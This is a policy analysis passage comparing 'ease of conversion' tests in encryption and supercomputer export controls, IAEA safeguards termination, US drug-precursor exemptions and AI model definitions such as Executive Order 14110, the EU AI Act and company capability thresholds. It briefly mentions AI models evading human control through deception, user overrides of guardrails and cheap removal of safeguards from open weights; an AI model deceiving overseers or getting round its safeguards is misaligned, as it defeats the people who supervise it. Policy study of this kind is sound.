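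Foreign availability was a stronger argument against controls on encryption than against controls on supercomputers. Anyone who understands the published mathematics can write an encryption program without a factory. In October 2000 the US government chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers to replace DES. A ban on American exports could hardly stop foreign companies from offering strong encryption when some of the best designs were already foreign.

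### Two rules that depend on ease

The US control list still covers products that use conventional encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, including almost every phone, browser and messaging app. Regulators have added exceptions, some of which depend on how easily someone could change the product.

The Wassenaar countries adopted the mass-market note in 1998, at first with a 64-bit limit that they removed two years later. It releases a product from the stricter encryption controls if shops or websites sell it to the public without restriction and users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. It also requires that the "cryptographic functionality cannot easily be changed by the user".

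The public-sale condition is similar to controllability, since no government can track millions of copies of a product. The condition on changes prevents a company from selling a general toolkit for building encryption as if it were an ordinary consumer app. Like "readily" in the Gun Control Act, "easily" has no numerical threshold. The note does specify that the change must be difficult for the user, but not how skilled that user is. A programmer might replace an app's encryption within an hour, while most of the app's customers could not do so at all.

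Open-source software fits this test badly because anyone can edit the code. The 2000 rule dealt with it separately by letting people publish encryption source code if they notified the government. Regulators did not have to decide how easy the code was to edit, but they gave up control over what people did with it.

The other rule concerns dormant functions. Manufacturers often ship a device with encryption built in but switched off, and sell a licence key to customers who want to use it. The control list covers encryption that is usable, has already been activated, or can be activated by any means other than "secure cryptographic activation". That term means a mechanism from the manufacturer that is tied to a single device or customer, such as a serial-number licence key.

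A network router exported with dormant encryption is an encryption product from the start if its owner can turn the encryption on in a menu. If activation requires a unique key from the manufacturer, the router is not treated as an encryption product until someone activates the encryption. The export rule therefore counts fewer dormant features than the Second Circuit did in *King*, the autodialer case, where the court counted every feature that was present but switched off.

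Companies could easily abuse this exception if they were allowed to send the router first and the key later. The list therefore also controls the means of activation, so the exporter must comply with the encryption rules when it supplies the key. The firearms and autodialer cases left a similar gap, since it was unclear whether the law covered a drilling guide from an unconnected company or software that a seller offered separately. Controlling the item that completes the conversion closes that gap, but only if few people can make the item. If hackers learn to generate the licence keys themselves, the activation is no longer secure and the exception is no longer justified.

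### Did repeated revision mean failure?

Officials had always expected to change the MTOPS threshold because they knew computers would keep improving. When they revised the controls in 1993, they planned to review them again within 18 to 24 months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the level that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier. If the government had kept the old threshold, it would have been licensing exports of ordinary office computers. The increases therefore do not by themselves show that the control failed.

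There is only weak evidence that the computers still under control were the ones that made a military difference. GAO found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's computing needs. In 2001 the Energy Department had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The lowest threshold that could be enforced had risen far above what at least some weapons work required, so for that work there was probably no longer a threshold that was both enforceable and useful.

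The State Department accepted much of this but reached the opposite conclusion from GAO. It argued that most weapons design had always been possible on uncontrolled computers and only took slightly longer. If so, raising the threshold did little harm, but the control had not been achieving much before either. GAO answered that faster computers let designers study harder problems and shorten the time to a full-scale test. Both could be right about different countries, and the government had not studied which countries gained most.

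Licensing could still have helped track where the computers went. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Licences set conditions on where buyers could keep the computers and how they could use them. But by early 2002 more than 700 checks on exported computers in China were outstanding, and conditions do little to stop a buyer from using a computer for weapons research if nobody checks them.

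The revisions kept the rule enforceable but did not show that it was still worth enforcing, because availability can justify raising a threshold without showing whether the new one still prevents any harm. Congress had required presidents to address whether the thresholds did so, and their answers were repeatedly incomplete. According to LegiStorm's listing of a June 2006 GAO report, the justification for the new formula's threshold did not fully meet the 1998 law's requirements either.

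When President Clinton raised the threshold to 85,000 in January 2001, he said he supported ending export controls on fast computers because no meaningful standard for them existed. He kept the controls because the 1998 law required them, and recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal those provisions. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

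## Nuclear material and drug precursors: when controls end

Computers left US export control once they had become too common to track. Nuclear material and the chemicals used to make illegal drugs can also leave control, when the dangerous substance has become too difficult to recover. The test is how hard it would be to undo whatever made the substance harmless. This reverses the practicability test in firearms law, which is how easily someone could make a harmless object dangerous.

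### "Practicably irrecoverable"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, include inspections, seals, cameras and accounts of how much material each facility holds. Most countries' safeguards agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153.

*A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by Fattah and Khlebnikov, quotes paragraph 11 of that text. Under that paragraph, safeguards end when the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, has been diluted so that it is "no longer usable" for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or has become "practicably irrecoverable".

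The third ground, that material is practicably irrecoverable, is the hardest to define. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) says material meets this standard if producing similar material from scratch would be more economical than recovering it. New production therefore serves as a reference object, much as the starter gun did in VanDerStok. The test doesn't require a dollar figure, and it still works if both costs change together.

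The guide also explains, more loosely, that recovery may be technically possible but would take so much time and money that a country would probably be noticed doing it, and would more likely get the material some other way. The risk of detection matters because a country might pay more to recover old material than to produce new material if recovery were easier to hide. A test that compared only costs could then end controls on material that a secret weapons programme would want.

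### How far material is from a weapon

The IAEA also needs to know how much material is enough for a nuclear explosive and how soon a country could use it. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The current figures are 8 kg of plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses during manufacture.

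Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Starting material | IAEA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap containing either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment, or thorium | 3–12 months |

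The estimates assume that the country already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts. They exclude transport and final assembly. In the first section's formula, the IAEA treats most of the one-off cost, F, as already paid. The estimates would be far too short for a country starting from nothing, but the IAEA uses them to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. A longer estimate would give too little warning if a country had prepared in secret.

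Conversion time therefore affects how strict the control is, whereas "readily" in the Gun Control Act determines only whether an object is controlled. The IAEA's older inspection criteria assumed that any country might have the necessary facilities. Since the early 2000s the agency has also written plans for individual countries, with a country's technical capabilities as one of six factors. These plans direct inspections to where they are most useful, but only if the IAEA judges those capabilities correctly.

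### Conditioned waste

In mid-1994, the IAEA adopted a policy on ending safeguards for nuclear waste, according to *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards*. The policy focused on conditioned waste from reprocessing, the separation of plutonium and uranium from used fuel. Conditioning means binding the waste into a solid such as cement or glass.

The IAEA generally allows a higher concentration of nuclear material in waste if the material would be harder to recover. Loose waste has the lowest limit. The limit is higher if the waste is so radioactive that people could work on it only in a heavily shielded facility, or if an operator has repeatedly tried and failed to extract the remaining material. Countries can usually negotiate the exact values case by case.

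The IAEA typically also limits the total amount of nuclear material in loose waste that can leave safeguards, for example to a percentage of a significant quantity for the whole country. Without that limit, a country could release thousands of drums that each contained very little material but together held enough for a weapon. A rule that limits only the cost per result has the same gap.

Experts have disagreed about how to measure the difficulty of recovering nuclear material from waste. Hogue, Moran and colleagues recount in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits* that advisers in the 1990s used cost as a stand-in for effort when recommending limits for conditioned waste. In 2016 a new group of experts wanted the limits to reflect technical difficulty more clearly. They recommended that recovering plutonium or enriched uranium from waste should take ten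 times as much effort as producing it from ore. For natural uranium, equal effort would be enough.

Euratom, the European nuclear authority, based its limits for ending controls on the concentration of uranium in ore, which it sets at 1,000 grams per tonne, and adjusted them for more dangerous materials. The limits are easy to apply, but they are the same for every form of waste, whether the material is locked in glass or lying in a loose heap.

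Hogue and colleagues propose a formula that combines the two approaches. It multiplies the estimated effort of recovery by the significant quantity, then scales the result so that the limit for ore is 1,000 grams per tonne. At equal effort, the limit for plutonium would be 1,250 times lower than for natural uranium, because the significant quantities are 8 kg and 10 tonnes. The formula does not yet include the tenfold factor.

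They acknowledge that the effort estimates are somewhat subjective. They also leave out the work of obtaining and installing equipment, much of which they expect a country to have already. Courts applying the restoration test for firearms also disagreed over whether to count equipment.

### Spent fuel in a repository

Several countries plan to bury spent reactor fuel permanently in deep mines called geological repositories. Under the approach in the IAEA's *Technological Implications of International Safeguards for Geological Disposal of Spent Fuel* (2010), buried spent fuel stays under safeguards, even though it seems very hard to recover, because it remains a potential target for diversion. Glass blocks of reprocessing waste in the same repository are not subject to verification.

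The waste glass and the spent fuel are buried equally deep, so the difference must lie in the material. Reprocessing has removed most of the plutonium and uranium from the waste in the glass, and what remains is spread thinly through it. Spent fuel still contains its plutonium. Burial makes the fuel harder to reach but doesn't consume or dilute it, and a country able to dig a repository could probably reopen it.

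*International safeguards aspects of spent fuel in permanent geologic repositories* reports that some specialists strongly opposed this policy and considered it impractical to continue safeguards "ad infinitum". Their objection is reasonable, since repositories are designed to stay safe without monitoring, and inspections would burden later generations with a task that burial was supposed to spare them. But if safeguards ended on a fixed date, a country could wait for it. The IAEA holds that safeguards could continue for as long as its agreement with the country is in force. Finland, which has one of the most advanced repository programmes, must let inspectors verify the material at both its repository and the plant that seals the fuel in canisters, as the IAEA's *Verifying spent nuclear fuel in deep geological repositories* explains.

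Some arrangements fall between full control and release. A facility can classify material as "retained waste" if it is unrecoverable for the time being but does not meet the criteria for ending safeguards. The operator no longer has to include it in the regular inventory list, but the IAEA can still verify it. Similarly, safeguards can end on nuclear material in products such as alloys and ceramics if the material is practicably irrecoverable. If it is recoverable, the country can only ask for an exemption, and it must restore safeguards before processing or storing the material together with safeguarded material.

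### The chemical-mixture exemption

US drug law applies a similar test to precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that traffickers also use to make drugs. Sellers of listed chemicals must keep records and report certain transactions. When Congress created this system in 1988, it exempted all chemical mixtures. In the Federal Register (1998), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) wrote that the exemption gave traffickers "an unregulated source" of chemicals.

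The U.S. Congress narrowed the exemption in 1993. Under what is now 21 U.S.C. 802(39), the government can exempt a mixture only if the mixture "cannot be easily used in the illicit production of a controlled substance" and the listed chemicals in it "cannot be readily recovered". The first condition concerns the mixture as sold, and the second concerns what a buyer could extract from it with little effort. A mixture must meet both, whereas nuclear material needs to meet only one of the three conditions in INFCIRC/153.

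The 1988 United Nations drug convention similarly exempts preparations whose ingredients nobody can easily use or recover "by readily applicable means". That phrase puts the focus on methods traffickers could realistically use rather than everything a well-equipped chemist might manage.

For most listed chemicals, DEA has turned the test into a concentration limit, which is a proxy threshold. *Exempt chemical mixtures*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets limits from 0.1 to 80 per cent, depending on the chemical. A seller can check a percentage without estimating how hard recovery would be. Some chemicals have no exempt concentration. For several others, dissolving the chemical in an inert liquid does not count as making a mixture, so a seller cannot escape the rules merely by diluting it.

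DEA can also exempt individual products on application, which corrects some of the proxy's mistakes. Ephedrine, an ingredient in medicines that traffickers use to make methamphetamine, has no exempt concentration, but DEA has exempted laboratory samples of blood and urine that contain billionths of a gram of it per millilitre.

### Who has to prove it

In both systems, whoever wants something released has to justify it. A country must give the IAEA details such as the concentration, quantity and chemical form of the nuclear material and how evenly it is spread through the waste. Even if the country meets the conditions, the IAEA still has to decide whether to release the material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018) states that the IAEA "may" end safeguards when the US government requests it.

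According to the eCFR's *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application*, a manufacturer applying to DEA must disclose the mixture's full composition, explain how the mixture meets both conditions, and accept that the agency can later end the exemption. Each manufacturer must apply separately, even if a competitor already has an exemption for the same formulation.

Under the U.S. Code's *Burden of proof; liabilities*, a person who claims an exemption in court has "the burden of going forward with the evidence", and the government does not have to disprove the exemption. The person must produce some evidence, which is less demanding than persuading the court.

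Whether an item starts out controlled determines who benefits from doubt. In a firearms prosecution, the government must prove that a kit is a firearm, so doubt about how readily someone could convert it helps the seller. A chemical mixture or a drum of nuclear waste starts out controlled, so doubt about recovery keeps it controlled. Harmless products therefore stay regulated until somebody applies for their release, though DEA's concentration limits reduce this problem by exempting many mixtures automatically.

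### When recovery gets easier

DEA can withdraw an exemption by publishing an order that names a product for which it has found evidence of diversion. Companies and others then have 60 days to object. The agency can also change the concentration limits after actual or attempted diversion. Because DEA uses these powers in response to misuse, if someone discovers an easier way to recover a chemical from a mixture, the mixture may remain exempt until traffickers start buying it. Even while it is exempt, people can still be prosecuted for illegally possessing or distributing the listed chemicals.

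Nuclear waste that has left safeguards does not automatically return to them when recovery gets cheaper. Instead, before releasing conditioned waste, the IAEA generally requires the country to:

- disclose where the waste is;
- report any later move;
- give advance notice of any processing to recover the material;
- accept safeguards again before that processing starts.

Safeguards therefore return when someone plans to recover the material, whether or not technology has changed. Under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, by contrast, a file can become personal data again while nobody is using it. The nuclear rule is much easier to follow, but it relies on countries to report their own plans, which a country recovering material in secret would not do.

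Outside checks on released waste are limited. Hogue and colleagues write that a country with only a basic comprehensive agreement has no reporting duties after safeguards end, which is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's four conditions. Countries that have also accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, must report the location or further processing of waste of higher radioactivity that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors may visit it.

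### Material and copied files

Both systems depend on physical facts that do not apply to digital files. Reactors use up uranium and drug laboratories use up chemicals, but running a file does not use it up. Storing a file among millions of harmless ones does not dilute it either, because a computer can easily search through them.

Extracting a second 8 kg of plutonium from similar waste would take roughly as much processing as the first, but a disabled AI function may need to be restored only once. If a developer disables a dangerous function in a file before publishing it, one skilled person may be able to restore the function and share the result with everyone else. A test of how hard recovery is for a typical user would then miss the main risk.

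The comparison with producing something from scratch is also less reassuring for files. Nuclear waste can leave safeguards because a country would find it easier to produce new material, but inspectors also look for secret production. With a file, the easier alternative may be another file that nobody controls. Releasing the first file might then do little additional harm, as with encryption software that foreign companies already sold, but that would not make it harmless.

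Mistakes are also harder to correct with files, because a published file, such as an open-weight model, cannot be recalled, and neither can published personal data. If DEA withdraws an exemption, by contrast, new sales come under control and buyers eventually use up what they have. The IAEA usually knows where conditioned waste is stored. For files, a temporary status like that of retained waste would be safer than an exemption that a regulator can withdraw. The holder would keep the file private while others tested how easily someone could restore the dangerous function.

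## AI definitions based on capability and ease of modification

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came close to a "readily converted" test for AI. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" to include models that were good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be good at them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but its wording still shows what drafters have to decide before they include ease of modification in a definition.

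*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and was applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

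The order gave three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. Under the order, technical safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

Companies developing these models had to report to the government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this duty depended on training compute until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. Developers could therefore tell whether they had to report without working out whether their models were easy to modify. No body of rulings and worked examples developed around the phrase about ease of modification, as it has around "readily" in firearms law.

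### Easy for whom, and at what cost?

The order did not specify who would modify the model. "Non-experts" appears only in the weapons example, where it describes the people who use the model. The text seems to allow for an expert modifying a model that novices then use.

The order did not specify who must be able to modify the model easily. If it can be anyone, "easily" loses much of its meaning, because a leading AI laboratory could easily teach a capable model almost any skill that its own researchers understand. If it has to be a typical user, the definition does not account for an expert who publishes a modified copy. A drafter could avoid both problems by naming an actor of intermediate ability, such as a small team with ordinary machine-learning skills.

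The order's definition also did not mention money, time or equipment, whereas ATF's definition of "readily" lists eight factors for a manufacturer to consider. Under the order, a developer whose model needed $5,000 of fine-tuning and a week of work could only guess whether that was easy. The developer could also dispute what counted as modifying the model, because on a strict reading, giving the model a code-running tool modifies only the system around it.

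It is also debatable whether a model that succeeds once in ten tries exhibits "high levels of performance", and the answer probably depends on the harm. That success rate would be poor for a customer-service program but alarming for a program that breaks into power stations.

### Lower than what?

The weapons example covered helping non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" a weapon. Because of the "or", a model could qualify by helping with only one of these steps. A novice who can design a weapon but cannot make it is much less dangerous than one who can do both. The word "substantially" may have been meant to exclude help that does not make the hardest step easier, but the order did not specify whether to judge each step separately or the whole path to a weapon.

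It is also unclear whether "substantially" refers to a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. That is a fivefold increase, but 995 novices in 1,000 would still fail. The model would add about 0.04 expected successes if ten people tried, and 40 if 10,000 tried. A drafter who cares about the number of successful attacks would therefore need to estimate how many people would try, and such estimates are very uncertain.

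Whether a model lowers a barrier also depends on the baseline, which could be a person with a library, a search engine, or last year's best open-weight model. The same model can lower the barrier relative to one baseline but not another, and the order does not specify which to use.

The cyberattack example required automated discovery and exploitation of flaws "against a wide range of potential targets" and did not mention a user. This criterion concerns the strength of the attack, so the definition as a whole was not limited to models that help amateurs, and a model could qualify even if only professionals could operate it.

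### The clause on safeguards

Because of the clause on safeguards, a developer could not avoid the definition by training its model to refuse, however hard the safeguards were to defeat. The phrase "easily modified" covered skills the model lacked, which counted only if someone could easily add them. A developer could therefore take a model outside the definition by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, provided that nobody could easily put the knowledge back. The distinction is sensible in principle but harder to apply in practice, because a tester who sees a model fail has to find out whether the knowledge is absent or suppressed.

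One objection is that the clause treated a closely monitored model in a developer's own data centre like one that anyone can download. This would be a serious fault in a ban on models, but it matters less in a reporting requirement, because the government may want to know about a dangerous capability even when it is well safeguarded.

### Federal policy by late 2026

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It contains no public definition of a dangerous model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as covered, after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before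 they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The new term is narrower and vaguer than the old one. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order also leaves out the assumed user, ease of modification and safeguards. The NSA's classified threshold may address all three, but developers cannot check. According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers cannot opt out of the assessment and may never learn the result.

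The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

Secrecy prevents developers from designing models that fall just short of the threshold, as sellers of unfinished gun parts did with ATF's rules, but it also prevents them from knowing in advance whether a model will meet it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls solved this problem for encryption and computers by publishing the thresholds and keeping the assessment methods classified, and she proposes the same for AI. This seems feasible because a public threshold need not reveal the test questions,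 although a capability is much harder to express as a single number than a key length is.

A second criticism concerns who applies the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the standards, leaving the final decision with the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the more basic problem that major developers could decline to take part.

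Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed controls on specific AI models without setting out a definition. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. This included access by foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic's account in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it cited "national security authorities".

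Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use, and reports that the department acted on claims that users could override them. If the guardrails were the only difference, Executive Order 14110 would have classified the two models identically from the start. The 2026 approach let the public use Fable 5 until officials came to doubt its guardrails.

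The department withdrew the controls at the end of June. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. "Now" suggests that something had changed, but he gave no standard that other developers could use to judge their own models.

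The consequences also reached OpenAI, which on 26 June limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is critical of the administration, but its inference is reasonable. If a model's release depends on government approval, the missing definition matters almost as much as it would in a licensing statute.

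Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The commitments summarised in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) concern internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and none sets a capability threshold. In early December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

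### The EU's relative test

The EU AI Act instead places extra duties on a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which is mainly a model with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The leading models thus serve as a reference object, like the starter gun in firearms law, but the standard rises as they improve.

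That definition doesn't specify a user, a harmful task or a conversion cost, so a regulator can apply it without deciding what a novice could do with a pathogen. However, a model can fall behind the leading models without becoming less dangerous. A model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's network this year can probably still do so in two years, when much better models exist. Read literally, the definition's comparison could exclude it by then.

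*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials can evaluate with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

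For such a designation, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations;
- the model's reach among businesses in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion in Annex XIII addresses modification, by including how adaptable the model is to new tasks and what tools it can use. The last two criteria measure how widely people use the model. Popularity counts in favour of regulation here, whereas in the autodialer cases the popularity of smartphones counted against regulating them. The difference makes sense because the duties fall on the model's provider, not its users, so wider use increases the potential harm without increasing the number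 of people regulated.

### Capability levels in company policies

Some developers use their own definitions to decide which safeguards to apply. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

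The Critical level requires far more independence. A model reaches it if, with tools, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". The user's skill hardly matters at this level, because they only have to state an aim. Cost still matters, but the definition does not mention it, so a model that needed $1 million of inference for each exploit would seem to qualify just as one that needed $100 would.

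Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons define the user more precisely. CB-1 concerns significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as people with an undergraduate science degree, in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help to more capable attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

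| Definition | Assumed user | Required help or performance | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, weapons example | "Non-experts" | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | None |
| Executive Order 14110, cyber example | None | Powerful automated attacks on a wide range of targets | None |
| EU high-impact capabilities | None | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | Other models |
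| OpenAI High, cyber | None | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations | "Existing" bottlenecks |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Someone who at most states a goal | Exploits or novel attacks without human help | None |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help with catastrophic weapons | None in the threshold itself |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Attackers such as expert-backed teams | Significant help with novel, far worse weapons | None in the threshold itself |

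Both companies applied these levels in 2026. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this classification as a precaution. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, named Astra the company's first Critical model. Two days later OpenAI began the release with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It therefore classified Astra by what the model could do without those refusals, much as Executive Order 14110 would have, and used the safeguards to decide who could have which version.

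In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The two statements can both be true because CB-2 also requires help with a novel and far more destructive kind of weapon. A reader who overlooked that requirement and considered only the assumed user and the word "significantly" might have expected the opposite decision.

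Under the "could not rule out" standard of proof, doubt leads to stronger safeguards, just as doubt about a chemical mixture keeps it under US drug controls. This is important because a developer that waited for proof might not strengthen its safeguards until after an attack. But the companies choose when to express such doubt, and they write, apply and can revise the definitions themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA's double role applies at least as strongly to them, because they also profit from releasing the models.

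### Why potential capability matters for open weights

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June letter, according to Mondaq, and Anthropic disabled access. It could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies that others had downloaded.

Open-weight models provide the best argument for a definition that covers potential capability. Regulators can wait until someone demonstrates a dangerous use of a hosted model and then require changes, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent dangerous uses after releasing it. A test limited to what the model does at release does not cover later modifications, and people can cheaply remove the safeguards on open weights.

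A definition based on potential can easily cover too much. If modest fine-tuning could make any strong general model dangerous, "easily modified" covers all of them, including those that hospitals and security researchers use for legitimate work. Such a definition also makes developers responsible for predicting modifications that nobody has invented yet. A fairer definition would set limits on the modifier's assumed skill and budget and have testers try to bring out the capability within those limits before release. Developers would then know what they had to show, although a determined attacker with a larger budget might still succeed later.

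### A definition based on effects

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that US policy has used computing power as a proxy for danger without settling which harms it was meant to prevent. They see Executive Order 14110 as an example because it was meant to address effects such as weapons and cyberattacks, but its reporting requirement was based on an input, computing power.

Rules for large models miss some small systems. The Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was made to train software to recognise radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. A model trained on it would probably not have met the requirements in US Executive Order 14110 for tens of billions of parameters and broad training data, even if it found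 targets well.

Gupta and Reddie's alternative defines AI weaponisation as either the intentional use of a system to cause certain effects or the system's "objective immediate capability" to cause them. The effects are physical, digital or psychological harm and a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict. The definition also covers systems that "materially facilitate" these effects, which Gupta and Reddie explain as reducing the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. The intentional-use test requires proof of intent, but the capability test applies whatever the developer intended. Because a system can meet the capability test before anyone has used it, the definition depends less on actual harm than the label "effects-based" suggests.

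It also has its own modification test, which requires the harm to be immediate or achievable with "trivial modification". A crop-monitoring model that could identify military targets only after substantial retraining is outside the definition.

This limit protects ordinary research, but "trivial" raises the same questions as "easily". The crop example is ambiguous because retraining a small image-recognition model may be cheap for someone who already has the right dataset, even though the technical change would be substantial. A test based on cost might cover many harmless vision models, while one based on technical change could miss an inexpensive route to a weapon. Gupta and Reddie seem to prefer the technical measure, and their definition would still cover the model once it was retrained.

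They propose deciding cases with benchmarks that regulators keep up to date. Each would specify the data, performance measure, conditions of use and hardware. A cyber benchmark, for example, would measure how long a model takes to find a flaw and how often its exploit works under realistic limits on access. They criticise the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark for mainly measuring knowledge, since a model can answer detailed questions about a weapon without being able to plan its production. The proposed tests would run in a secure government computing facility, and a finding that a model is dangerous on cheaper hardware would trigger changes to the Commerce Department's thresholds.

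This would provide much better evidence than parameter counts, and it would also pick up small specialised systems. Somebody would still have to judge what success rate is dangerous and how long a realistic attacker would keep trying. "Psychological harm" is a particularly broad category, although Gupta and Reddie limit it to uses such as large-scale propaganda designed to incite violence or disrupt civic processes.

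### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model can be capable of harm without adding much to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) centres its method for assessing open-weight models on marginal risk, which is the additional risk a model creates compared with existing technology. The method requires an analyst to identify the threat, examine existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence of what the model adds.

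The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a 2024 report required by Executive Order 14110. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The foreign-availability test in export law was based on a similar idea.

If the baseline moves with each release, a test can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose novices have a 1 per cent chance of completing some harmful task with the tools available in 2021, and five successive models each add one percentage point. Each model looks too small a step from its predecessor to justify stopping its release, but by the fifth the chance is 6 per cent, six times the starting level.

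OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its High threshold for biological and chemical threats by comparing what a novice can achieve with a model to what a novice could achieve with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the comparison captures cumulative progress since then. But it can also justify withholding a model when people could download an equally dangerous one, which would burden legitimate users and do little to hinder malicious ones.

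The two baselines suit different duties. Agencies that prepare hospitals or repair software need to know how much the danger has grown since a fixed date. An official deciding whether to block a release needs to know what blocking it would prevent, so the official should compare the model with what attackers can already get. A developer could claim that a rival's open-weight model is equally capable, and the official would then have to check whether that is true for the harmful task, including after modification.

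## AI definitions based on training compute and cost

Laws and bills aimed at the most advanced AI models mostly define them by how much computation a developer used to train them, which avoids questions about users and baselines. Some definitions also depend on the cost of training or how much the developer earns.

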